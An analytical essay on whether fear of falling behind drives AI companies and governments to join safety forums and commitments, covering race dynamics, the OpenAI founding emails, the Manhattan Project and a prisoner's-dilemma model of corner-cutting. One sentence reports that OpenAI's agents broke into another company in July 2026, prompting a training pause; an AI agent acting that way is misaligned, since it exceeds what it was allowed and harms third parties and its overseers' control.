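# Fear of Falling Behind as a Motive for AI Safety Engagement by Companies and Governments

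## The competitors and the safety commitments they have joined

Companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) compete for customers, investors and researchers, and governments compete over which country hosts the strongest of these companies. Since 2023, many of these companies and governments have also signed safety commitments together, founded joint bodies and let outsiders test AI models for danger. One possible explanation is competitive anxiety, the fear that a rival's advance will leave one worse off in capability, market position, influence over the rules or knowledge. Other explanations include legal duty, concern for reputation and fear of catastrophe, and a company or government may have several of these motives at once.

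Safety engagement means joining safety forums, signing commitments, publishing safety policies or admitting outside evaluators. Safety practice means what a developer does to reduce risk: testing, safeguards, security, and delaying or withholding a model. A company can sign a promise and test no more than it did before, so engagement is weak evidence of practice. It is even weaker evidence of motive, which outsiders can rarely observe and have to infer from what the competitors said and then did.

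### The contest in late 2026

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. In late 2026 the leading ones are the American companies OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT and the GPT models), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and Meta (Muse). Elon Musk's xAI (Grok) also competes with them. The main Chinese developers are Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot (Kimi), DeepSeek and Zhipu, also known as Z.ai (GLM).

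Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and records which model scores highest. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Seventeen models then held the lead up to June 2026, each for less than a hundred days, with a median of about seven weeks.

The count somewhat exaggerates how often the lead changes hands. Epoch treats any rise in the top score as a change of leader, even if the rise is within the margin of error. Some changes are also between models from the same company. By the dates in Epoch's data, OpenAI's o1 replaced its o1-mini, its GPT-5 replaced o3-pro, and its GPT-5 Pro replaced GPT-5. Still, the lead can pass between companies quickly. Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the top score on 18 November 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro passed it 23 days later. In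 June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came within 0.3 points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, with an uncertainty of several points on either score. By late November the two companies' best public models were level at about 174, according to the newsletter writer Parekh (2026), citing Epoch's index in *AI*.

Releases have bunched together too. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, Google released three Gemini 4 models on the 10th, 12th and 18th, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on the 17th. Training a large model takes months, so no company could have built its model in response to another's release that month, but it could have chosen when to release a finished one. The Indian newspaper Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counts 44 major models released by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in 2026 up to 18 November. They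 released twelve of those in the last six weeks, or two a week, compared with fewer than one a week earlier in the year. The count includes small, cheap models as well as flagships.

Who is ahead also depends on the measure. Arena is a website where people compare answers from anonymous models and vote for the better one. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reports that Google held the first three places in Arena's general ranking for 16 to 22 November, Meta held fourth and Anthropic held the next six. OpenAI, level with Anthropic on Epoch's index, had no model in the top ten. The votes record what users like rather than what a model can do, but a company that sells to those users has reason to care about both. Because the rankings differ so much, nearly every frontier developer can find one on which it is behind.

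Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed models by an average of four months from January to late May 2026. The lag grows to six months under a stricter test that requires the open model to outscore the closed one rather than match it. Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. The true gap may be wider, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and the leading closed developers sometimes don't release their strongest models.

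Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the lag of Chinese models overlaps with that of open-weight models. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 came from the United States, and Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have been seven months behind on average, with a range of four to 14. That comparison ends in December 2025, but later scores are consistent with it. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, released in May 2026, scored about the same as Gemini 3 Pro had six months before. The best Chinese model on Arena's general ranking, Moonshot's Kimi K3, was 22nd in November, while Alibaba's newest model was ninth in the separate ranking for web-page programming. If these rates held, the best Chinese models would roughly catch up with an American developer that made no progress for six or seven months.

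Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, the first listing by a major frontier developer. Anthropic (2026) reported gross proceeds of about $93.5 billion from the public sale and a further $26 billion from a private sale to seven technology companies, among them Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA. The offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting stock options and similar securities, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $81 billion at the end of October, $10 billion more than a month earlier. Parekh puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at close to $70 billion and its last private valuation at $1.25 trillion. Investors expect OpenAI to list as early as 2027.

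Those valuations assume that growth continues, and Anthropic has already agreed to buy nearly $900 billion of computing, according to Khaleej Times. That is about eleven times its annualised revenue in October. It made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. It could also lose customers. Meta, one of its largest, wants to rely more on its own models, and 59% of executives at large companies surveyed by the consultancy Capgemini planned to use more open-weight models in the coming year. Google competes with Anthropic but also supplies it with computing and owns some of its shares, so it gains a little when Anthropic does well.

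### What each kind of safety engagement costs

In a forum, competitors exchange research and work out common methods. Members contribute fees and staff time and decide what to share, so joining is a small commitment for a frontier developer. Members also learn how the others think about risk, which a company that doesn't join would miss.

Voluntary commitments are public promises with no legal penalty for breaking them. Signing one demands little of a company at first, and what it demands later depends on the wording. The most demanding wording dates from the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The UK government, which hosted the summit with South Korea, announced that 16 companies, some from China and the United Arab Emirates, had promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks. To keep this promise, a company might have to abandon a model in which it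 had invested heavily, but each company judges for itself what counts as sufficient.

The Seoul signatories also promised to publish safety frameworks, which are company policies stating which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. A framework constrains a company more than a general promise does, because staff, journalists and regulators can compare a release with the published text, and because a safeguard that is not ready can delay a launch. However, the company may rewrite its framework.

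AI safety institutes are government bodies that study or test advanced models for danger. States fund them and staff them with experts whom companies would gladly hire. At the Seoul summit, ten countries and the European Union agreed to link their institutes in an international network (Dods Political Intelligence, *AI Seoul Summit Rundown*). China did not sign the leaders' declaration (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024), although a Chinese company, Zhipu, signed the industry commitments at the same summit.

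Outside evaluation is the most demanding commitment for a developer, since it takes time before a launch and gives outsiders access to an unreleased model. Around the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, several developers agreed to let governments test models before release. Accounts differ on how many. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* counts eight companies, while Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) refers to four major developers. Computer Weekly also cites a Politico report that three of the four had still not given the British institute that access by late April 2024. The institute was less than six months old, so reluctance is not the only possible reason for the delay.

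In 2026, a draft US presidential order would have given the government 90 days with a powerful new model before its release. Industry figures objected, and the order that President Trump signed cut the period to 30 days, according to PPC Land (2026). Fortune (2026) describes the arrangement as voluntary and suggests that a longer period might have seemed too burdensome in such a competitive industry. By Epoch's figures, 90 days is almost twice as long as the median model stays on top, and 30 days is more than half that time. The delay would be shorter if the government tested the model while the developer was finishing its own checks.

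### Forums and commitments, 2023 to 2026

| Date | Forum or commitment | Members | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House voluntary commitments | Seven US companies, 15 by the end of 2023; Apple from July 2024 | Test models for danger before release, guard unreleased models against theft, help users recognise AI-made content |
| July 2023 | Frontier Model Forum | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI; Amazon and Meta from 2024 | Share safety research and methods |
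| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | Identify the risks of advanced AI together and cooperate on policy |
| May 2024 | Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 16 companies from the US, China, the Middle East and elsewhere; others later | Publish safety frameworks; hold back models whose risks they cannot sufficiently reduce |
| December 2024 | Chinese AI Safety Commitments | 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu | Set up safety teams, test models for danger, protect data and infrastructure |
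| February 2025 | Paris AI Action Summit statement | About 60 countries and bodies, including China and India; not the US or UK | Make AI open, inclusive, safe and sustainable |
| July 2025 | EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and others; xAI for the safety chapter only; not Meta | Assess and reduce severe risks, document models, respect copyright |
| February 2026 | India AI Impact Summit declaration and company commitments | More than 80 countries and bodies, including the US and China; developers separately | Widen access to AI; developers share data on use and test in more languages |
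| September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Set up internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee |

Press accounts sometimes misstate who made which commitments. Total Telecom, for instance, describes the Bletchley Declaration as a pledge by companies, but only governments signed it. Some commitments also gained members after the original signing. Apple joined the White House commitments a year after the first signatories (White House, 2024), and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the official page for the Seoul commitments, had added further organisations by February 2025. Late joiners are useful evidence on motive because they decided after seeing which of their rivals had signed.

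Of the company commitments, only the Seoul commitments were made by both American and Chinese developers. The others follow national or regional lines, even where their content is similar. The EU code also differs in its legal footing. Signing is optional, but it gives companies a way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, which binds them whether or not they sign.

The Accord of September 2026 has no such law behind it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that no one can enforce it in court, though its terms leave room for later legislation. The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting without signing, as did Amazon's founder. The signatories agreed to outside audits, but Business Standard's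 *US AI accord* points out that the text sets up no common auditor and no single method of testing. Two companies could therefore both comply and face checks of very different severity. As these reports describe them, the accord's four layers of control include no promise like the one at Seoul to hold back a model that is too dangerous.

### Competitors who call the contest dangerous

Several of these signatories have said both that they must not lose and that the contest puts people at risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called on the industry to slow the development and release of more powerful models because advances could outpace society's ability to manage them. Two months after he signed the Accord, Anthropic held the largest share sale on record to fund more of that development. The company warned in its filing to investors that building highly advanced models could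 raise the risk that they cause harm, Khaleej Times reported. Peter Singlehurst of the fund manager Baillie Gifford, an early investor, gave the commercial reason for continuing: "the vast amount of value will accrue to whoever is at the frontier".

Trump has also both resisted and supported AI safety measures. Fortune reported that in May 2026 he cancelled the signing of the model-review order, telling reporters he did so because the United States was leading China and he wanted nothing that would "get in the way of that lead". Within weeks he signed a milder version, and in September he signed the Accord while continuing to support rapid AI development.

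A developer can sincerely fear both an accident and being overtaken by its rivals. If it slows down alone, it gives up revenue and influence and remains exposed to whatever its rivals build. Either fear gives it a reason to sign a safety commitment alongside its competitors, so an observer cannot tell from the signature alone which fear motivated it.

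## What competitive anxiety is and how to recognise it as a motive

Competitive anxiety combines the belief that a rival may pull ahead with the belief that one will be worse off if it does. Both beliefs can be wrong. A developer may fear a rival that has already given up, or feel safe from one that is about to overtake it. Competition, by contrast, is a fact about a market or relations between states, and it can exist without anyone being afraid.

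AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, distinguishes a true race, in which the incentives reward winning, from a situation in which people are merely racing. The difference matters because people cite the importance of winning to justify moving fast at others' expense and giving up on coordination with rivals, and that justification holds only if the incentives really form a race.

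### Motives that resemble competitive anxiety

An anxious company wants to avoid being overtaken, whereas an ambitious one wants to be first for the profit or the prestige, even if nobody is close behind. They behave alike in a close contest. With a comfortable lead, the anxious company can slow down, but the lead gives the ambitious company no reason to do so.

Some people talk about a race to win subsidies, contracts or lighter regulation. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website against a Californian bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The firm may have believed this, but it invests in AI companies, so it had a reason to make the claim either way.

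Imitation can also look like competitive anxiety. A company that doesn't know what a good safety policy contains may copy one from its peers, assuming they have thought about it. It isn't worried about its peers' progress and would copy a university or a standards body just as readily.

Fear of the technology itself is fear of harm from AI no matter who builds it, even oneself. It often concerns a shared hazard, which is a danger that harms every competitor no matter which one causes it.

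### What a competitor can lose

The most obvious fear is of falling behind in capability. In 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race for artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines AGI as AI that would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. An actor that fears losing such a race has little reason to accept limits unless a common rule binds its rivals too.

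A company can also lose customers and staff, which gives it a reason to make safety promises that buyers and recruits will notice. Governments worry more about losing a say over the rules. Transformer reported that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, wrote in 2026 that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting any other nation set the global standard. A government with that fear has a reason to attend any meeting where others might write the standard, even if it doubts that the standard is needed.

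The remaining fear is of not knowing what rivals have. A company or government that cannot see a rival's work may assume the worst, and a forum or an exchange of test results partly eases this fear. Because these fears call for different kinds of engagement, a company can eagerly join a forum and refuse a binding limit without contradicting itself.

### Two counterfactual tests

The no-rivals test is whether an actor would still join if its rivals vanished but the danger remained. The no-danger test is whether it would still join if the technology were harmless but the rivals remained. Together, the tests have four possible results.

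| Joins without rivals? | Joins without danger? | What the answers suggest |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Competitive anxiety, imitation or a wish for favours |
| Yes | No | Fear of the technology itself |
| No | No | Fear of what a rival would do with a dangerous technology |
| Yes | Yes | Either fear would be enough, or another motive is at work |

A developer's fear of AI's dangers and its fear of a rival winning can depend on each other. The developer may believe that AI is dangerous mainly in a careless rival's hands. It would then see little danger if the rival did not exist, and would not mind the rival winning if AI posed no danger.

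The no-rivals test needs care when applied to forums of competitors, because a company without rivals could not join one. It is fairer to ask whether the company would do the same work with universities or a government laboratory. Since no one can remove a company's rivals to see what it does, observers have to look for moments when a rival drops out or the danger seems to change, or for private documents in which people explain their reasons.

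### What each motive predicts

| Motive | Timing | Content of promises | Response when a rival defects | Cost borne alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive anxiety | After a rival joins or gains ground | Conditions that depend on what rivals do | Loosens its own safeguards | Little |
| Fear of the technology | After accidents or alarming tests | Limits that depend on the danger | Keeps safeguards that still reduce harm | Some, where acting alone helps |
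| Ambition to lead | When it is strong enough to set terms | Standards that it already meets | Carries on, and may advertise the contrast | Some, as an investment |
| Race talk to win favours | When a law or contract is pending | Vague promises, specific requests | Uses the defection as an argument | None |
| Imitation | After several peers have joined | Wording close to theirs | Waits to see what most peers do | Little |

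These predictions follow from what each actor thinks it gains. An anxious company signs a safety agreement partly to hold its rivals to the same terms, so it has less reason to keep to those terms once a rival breaks them. If a company signs because it fears its own model, the safeguards on that model are still useful to it after a rival defects.

Conditional promises are weaker evidence of competitive anxiety than they look. A competitor clause lets a company lower its safeguards if a rival has a comparable model with weaker ones. A company that fears falling behind would want such a clause, but so might one that fears catastrophe, if it thinks holding back achieves nothing once a rival has released the same capability. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes a July 2026 petition in which more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked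 Washington to back an international framework for slowing development. The signatories wrote that no laboratory could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", a statement someone could sign out of either fear.

A sacrifice that a company makes alone is better evidence that it fears the technology, because a company that feared only its rivals would avoid it. For example, Altman said OpenAI paused model training after its agents broke into another company in July 2026, although a company may also pause to protect its reputation. Refusing to slow down alone is only weak evidence that a developer doesn't fear the technology, because it may expect the sacrifice to do no good.

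### OpenAI's founding

Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015, left in 2018 and later sued it. The litigation made many of the founders' emails public. OpenAI (2024) also published a selection to answer Musk's claims, so the public record is incomplete and OpenAI chose part of it. Still, the founders wrote most of these emails years before the dispute, when they had less reason to tailor them for outsiders.

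On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a non-profit that would hold the technology for the world, and promised to support regulation. In November he proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might compromise humanity's safety.

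In February 2016, Musk combined the two fears in one sentence when he wrote that it would be "really bad news" if Google's laboratory DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He added that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He was discussing salaries, and concluded that OpenAI should pay whatever it took to hire the best people.

Altman's stated case for OpenAI disappears under the no-rivals test. He assumed that others would build AI regardless, and if nobody else could, there would have been no need to build it before Google. The no-danger test is harder to apply. Musk objected to one company controlling a very powerful technology, and most of that objection would disappear if AI were harmless, which points to fear of what a rival would do. Altman did not explain in that email why Google should not be first, so ordinary rivalry or ambition could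 have been enough to motivate him. Both tests apply to the reasons the founders gave and cannot rule out others.

OpenAI's safety promises may also have had different motives from its founding. On the day OpenAI announced itself, Altman warned Musk that DeepMind would soon make large counteroffers to its recruits, and suggested raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Later that day he reported that the recruits were in good spirits and joking that DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side. A few weeks later, co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that sharing research openly was the right strategy for recruitment in the short term, but that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. The public-spirited mission therefore helped OpenAI compete for staff, whether or not anyone adopted it for that purpose.

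Two years later the founders reconsidered the non-profit. In July 2017 Sutskever wrote to Musk and the co-founder Greg Brockman that being in the business of building safe AGI required "the best AI results each year" and an overwhelming hardware advantage. OpenAI then had 600 specialised chips for training AI, and Sutskever estimated that one Google division had about 100,000. On 13 July Brockman noted that he and Sutskever agreed with Musk that the non-profit might no longer be the right structure.

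Eight days later Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," he wrote, calling this perhaps "another reason to change course". Brockman agreed, and proposed becoming a for-profit company in 2018 and a government project later. They were moving away from the non-profit before China came up, so they would probably have done so without a Chinese rival. It is less clear whether they would have done so without Google, whose hardware they were trying to match.

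### The atomic bomb project after Germany dropped out

Alex Zhao, one of the OpenAI researchers who signed the 2026 petition, compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project. According to Axios, he warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. The comparison is useful because the Manhattan Project came close to being a real-world no-rivals test.

The leading émigré physicists and their American and British colleagues joined the American bomb project because Germany might build a bomb first, according to IEER's *Always the Target*. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who headed the project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". He had no intelligence about the German work, but assumed that German scientists were as able and well informed as his own. He was also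 arguing for faster work on the American project. At about the same time, as the Americans moved to full-scale production, the Germans decided that a bomb would take more effort than they could spare and stopped trying to keep up.

The Allies learned only gradually that Germany was not close to building an atomic bomb. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, replied in January 1944 that he could not accept this as final while some reports remained unexplained. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told members of Congress in February that the United States was probably in a race with Germany. In June he told some of them that it *had been* in one. In November the scientific head of an Allied mission to captured German laboratories concluded that Germany had no bomb and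 was unlikely to get one soon.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, asked to leave once he learned that Germany had abandoned its atomic bomb project. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944, the only scientist to leave Los Alamos for that reason. In an interview held by the National Security Archive, he explained that he had kept working until then because he thought the Germans might still find a shortcut.

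Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined because of Germany. *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 essay, gives their reasons for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove right. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. Rotblat was writing forty years later and had a moral stake in the question, but most of the reasons he gives have nothing to do with a rival's bomb. Such scientists would not have started the work without the German threat, but they did not need it to continue.

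Some of the remaining scientists and officials still feared a rival. Rotblat recalled Groves remarking at dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*, writes that as the fear of a German bomb faded, many project scientists acquired a new fear about the post-war period. One rival had partly replaced another, so the project never continued entirely without one. The war was also still going on, and the scientists were building a weapon rather than joining a safety commitment. The case therefore supports only a narrower point about AI, which is that a project begun out of fear of a rival can acquire staff, budgets and other purposes that keep it going after the rival is gone. For this reason, OpenAI's fear of Google in 2015 is poor evidence of why it signs commitments now.

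### Talk of a race as a risk in itself

The American scientists misjudged Germany with little public debate because their project was secret. In AI, politicians and executives announce the race openly, and *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) considers the risks of this talk as well as those of an actual race. These risks include corner-cutting on safety and governance and a greater chance of conflict. Talk could lead to these results even if it began as an exaggeration. Officials who hear that a rival is racing expect it to exploit any caution, so they loosen their own rules. The rival hears the same speeches, sees the looser rules and speeds up, making the original claim more accurate. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh therefore also look for ways of describing AI development that would encourage collaboration.

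Ó hÉigeartaigh has since gone further, arguing in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) that the US–China race for global dominance began as a fiction and in significant respects remains one. The real race to AGI, he writes, is among companies mostly based in the United States. An article in Transformer supports this with Chinese policy documents. China's main AI plan doesn't mention AGI and focuses on spreading AI applications through the economy, and its latest five-year plan proposes only to "explore development paths" for general AI. The article draws on a paper its writer co-wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so it is not independent confirmation. Rendall and colleagues also judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than AGI, and they warn the United States against provoking such a race.

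*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that officials and AI companies use the language of national security to resist regulation. It quotes Senator Ted Cruz as saying that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". According to Transformer, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Trump administration's AI plan, and invoked China in every policy proposal.

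People can benefit from a claim and still believe it. Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Yet Musk and Brockman treated China's plans as a serious concern in private emails that same year, when they had no official to persuade. Altman was not part of that exchange, and their worry was more modest than his claim: they feared that China would obtain OpenAI's work. Biden administration officials also told Axios journalists privately that they calculated every move to keep China from getting ahead. When people say the same thing in private and in public, that is some evidence that they believe it, though they can still be wrong about China.

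Others reply that the rivalry is real. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accept that the rhetoric reflects changes in strategy, since companies compete for scarce researchers and China has announced its ambition to lead. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said that they want to build AGI, and Chinese models have trailed American ones by only about seven months on average. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, notes that the Second World War would have turned out differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built the bomb first, but that coming second or third mattered less clearly in the Cold War. It argues that whether AI is a race depends on how powerful a weapon AI becomes, and on whether the United States and China are fighting for survival or competing for advantage.

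*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that racing to superintelligence would be a mistake even if it gave the winner a decisive military advantage. A government that races assumes that it would, and that states put their survival first. Under those assumptions, a rival that is about to lose has reason to risk war to prevent it, and the race also makes losing control of the technology more likely. A defender of racing could answer that losing to an authoritarian state would be worse than either risk. That answer depends on how likely the rival is to race if the other government does not, so evidence about Chinese intentions matters to both sides of the argument.

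The evidence that there is an AI race and the evidence that the race is a fiction mostly concern different contests. American companies plainly compete for the lead, and Chinese companies compete with them for users. There is much less evidence that the Chinese government is racing to build superintelligence. Transformer notes that the government has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a state-led project on that scale would need. Public plans may leave out secret work, but it would be hard to hide large data centres.

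It is harder to show that talk of a race has itself weakened safety. One participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai said that the opening line of the US AI plan, about a race for "global dominance", made it very difficult for Chinese advocates of safety rules to argue their case, but this is a single account. A more direct example is Trump's decision to cancel the signing of the model-review order. He gave the US lead over China as his reason, though the industry's objections also put pressure on him.

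## Why companies sign alongside their rivals

Fear of being overtaken gives a company a reason to refuse promises that could slow it down, but it can also lead the company to sign them. The company may want a common rule because the rule would slow its rivals too. It may worry that rivals will write the industry's standards without it. It may see that its peers have signed and expect customers or officials to ask why it hasn't. Or it may join to find out what its rivals know.

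### A rule that binds the others too

Suppose two companies, A and B, share a market worth 8 units of profit. Each can test its models fully or cut corners. If only one cuts corners, it releases sooner and takes 3 units from the other. Each company that cuts corners also raises the risk of an accident that would discredit the whole industry, and this added risk lowers both companies' expected profits by 2 units each. The numbers are invented to illustrate the incentives.

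| | B tests fully | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | A earns 4, B earns 4 | A loses 1, B earns 5 |
| **A cuts corners** | A earns 5, B loses 1 | Both earn 0 |

If A expects B to test fully, A earns 4 by testing fully too and 5 by cutting corners. If A expects B to cut corners, A loses 1 by testing fully and earns 0 by cutting corners. A does better by cutting corners whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both cut corners and earn 0, when both could have earned 4 by testing fully. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford applies it to AI companies, saying that those that ignore safety move faster and spend less, which pushes the others to follow.

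A fine of more than 1 unit for cutting corners would change the outcome. With a fine of 2, A would earn 3 by cutting corners if B tested and lose 2 if B didn't, so A would do better by testing in either case. Each company would accept the fine because it would also apply to the other. A promise with no penalty leaves the payoffs unchanged. A voluntary commitment therefore works only if someone notices a breach and the company that broke it suffers in some other way, such as by losing customers or being sued.

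The rule is valuable here only because the companies face both competition and the risk of an accident. Without the accident risk, each would earn 4 whether they both tested or both cut corners. If cutting corners won no customers, each would test fully without a rule. So a company that signs for this reason would not sign if it had no rivals or if there were no accident risk.

The White House commitments of July 2023 gave rival companies a weak common rule. The first seven signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, the text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. A company catching up with GPT-4 could therefore release its model without breaking the commitments. When eight more companies signed in September,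 the White House extended the scope to any model stronger than the signatory's own best one, but it still set up no way to monitor compliance. Companies that mainly wanted to restrain one another would have had reason to ask for stricter terms, though they were not the only ones deciding the wording.

A more recent plan fits better. In September 2026 The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies were preparing their own standards body, without government oversight. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, they had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft presidential order failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly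 opposed the idea. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

A body with government backing might have reached companies that didn't volunteer. 李 reports that the three companies do not expect the new body's first evaluations to cover Meta or many developers of open models, although it could include them later if their models become capable enough. A wish to bind rivals therefore explains the original plan better than the current one. Both accounts rely on The Information's unnamed sources.

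The White House Accord of September 2026 has moved slightly closer to a common rule. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the six signatories agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Shared deadlines mean that no signatory has to bear these costs long before the others. The Accord still does not provide for a common auditor.

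### A say in the standards

Public commitments tend to be broad. When companies promise to test their models for danger, someone still has to decide which tests count and what result should delay a launch. A company that takes part in those decisions can argue for methods it already uses, rather than risk having to rebuild its testing later to suit its rivals' methods.

A company that doesn't sign may still be held to the standard. Wildeford points out that courts deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what similar companies do. Failing to follow a practice that began as a voluntary commitment can therefore count against companies that never made the commitment.

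The Frontier Model Forum began five days after the first White House signing, with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as members. Ee and O'Brien noted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that Amazon, Meta and Inflection were missing and that it was unclear whether they would join. The founders required members to develop and deploy frontier models, as the Forum defined them, and to show a strong commitment to safety, according to Google's announcement, *Frontier Model Forum*. The current conditions, listed in the Forum's *Membership*, include publicly acknowledging the risks, having a review process that can delay or suspend a launch, and giving at least three years of financial support.

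The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists six directors, all of whom work for member companies. The Forum has published guidance on how to test models, which biological capabilities should trigger stronger safeguards, and how to use outside assessors. According to Wang and colleagues, it wrote some of this guidance partly to help companies meet their voluntary commitments. Members therefore help decide what counts as meeting commitments that non-members have also made.

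Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum in May 2024, the month of the Seoul summit. The dated guidance in the Forum's annual report starts that July, so they joined early enough to influence it. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that the Forum would let Meta focus on "identifying and sharing best practices", according to MediaPost's *Meta And Amazon Join Frontier Model Forum For AI Safety*. His statement could reflect a fear of exclusion, which companies rarely announce as their reason for joining, or a wish to learn or to improve Meta's products.

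The planned standards body would better test whether companies fear being absent. Its founders would write the criteria for which models need evaluation, and some people in the industry worry that developers of open models will have no part in writing them, 李 reports. If fear of absence is strong, companies outside the body should ask for a seat even if they dislike its purpose. If they ignore it, they probably do not expect its standards to affect them.

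### Signing because the others have

Companies don't have to explain why they haven't signed a commitment if nobody else has. Once a government has published a list of fifteen signatories, journalists and customers can ask a sixteenth company what it objects to. If the commitment requires little of the company, signing is easier than answering. Companies that join for this reason are likely to sign late, and they may accept terms that suit their business badly.

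Some companies in the second group of White House signatories match that description. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed in September 2023. The commitments included protecting the weights, or trained parameters, of unreleased models, but Wang and colleagues note that some signatories largely did not develop models.

Apple is a weaker example, because it stayed out for ten months after that. It signed in July 2024, after launching its own AI features, Apple Intelligence. If Apple had been embarrassed to be the exception, it could have signed much earlier, so its entry into the market seems a better explanation. The White House may also have chosen which companies to approach and when, in which case the timing would reflect its priorities more than the companies'.

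At Seoul, nine of the fifteen companies that had signed the White House commitments by then also signed the new ones. The other seven signatories were xAI, France's Mistral, South Korea's Naver and Samsung, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and China's Zhipu. Six White House signatories did not sign at the summit: Adobe, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. If companies signed only to imitate their rivals, those six would have signed too. The Seoul text was aimed at developers of the most capable models and included a promise to hold back a dangerous model, so companies evidently also considered whether the text applied to them and how much they would have to promise. Naver and Samsung may have signed just because a host government asked them to.

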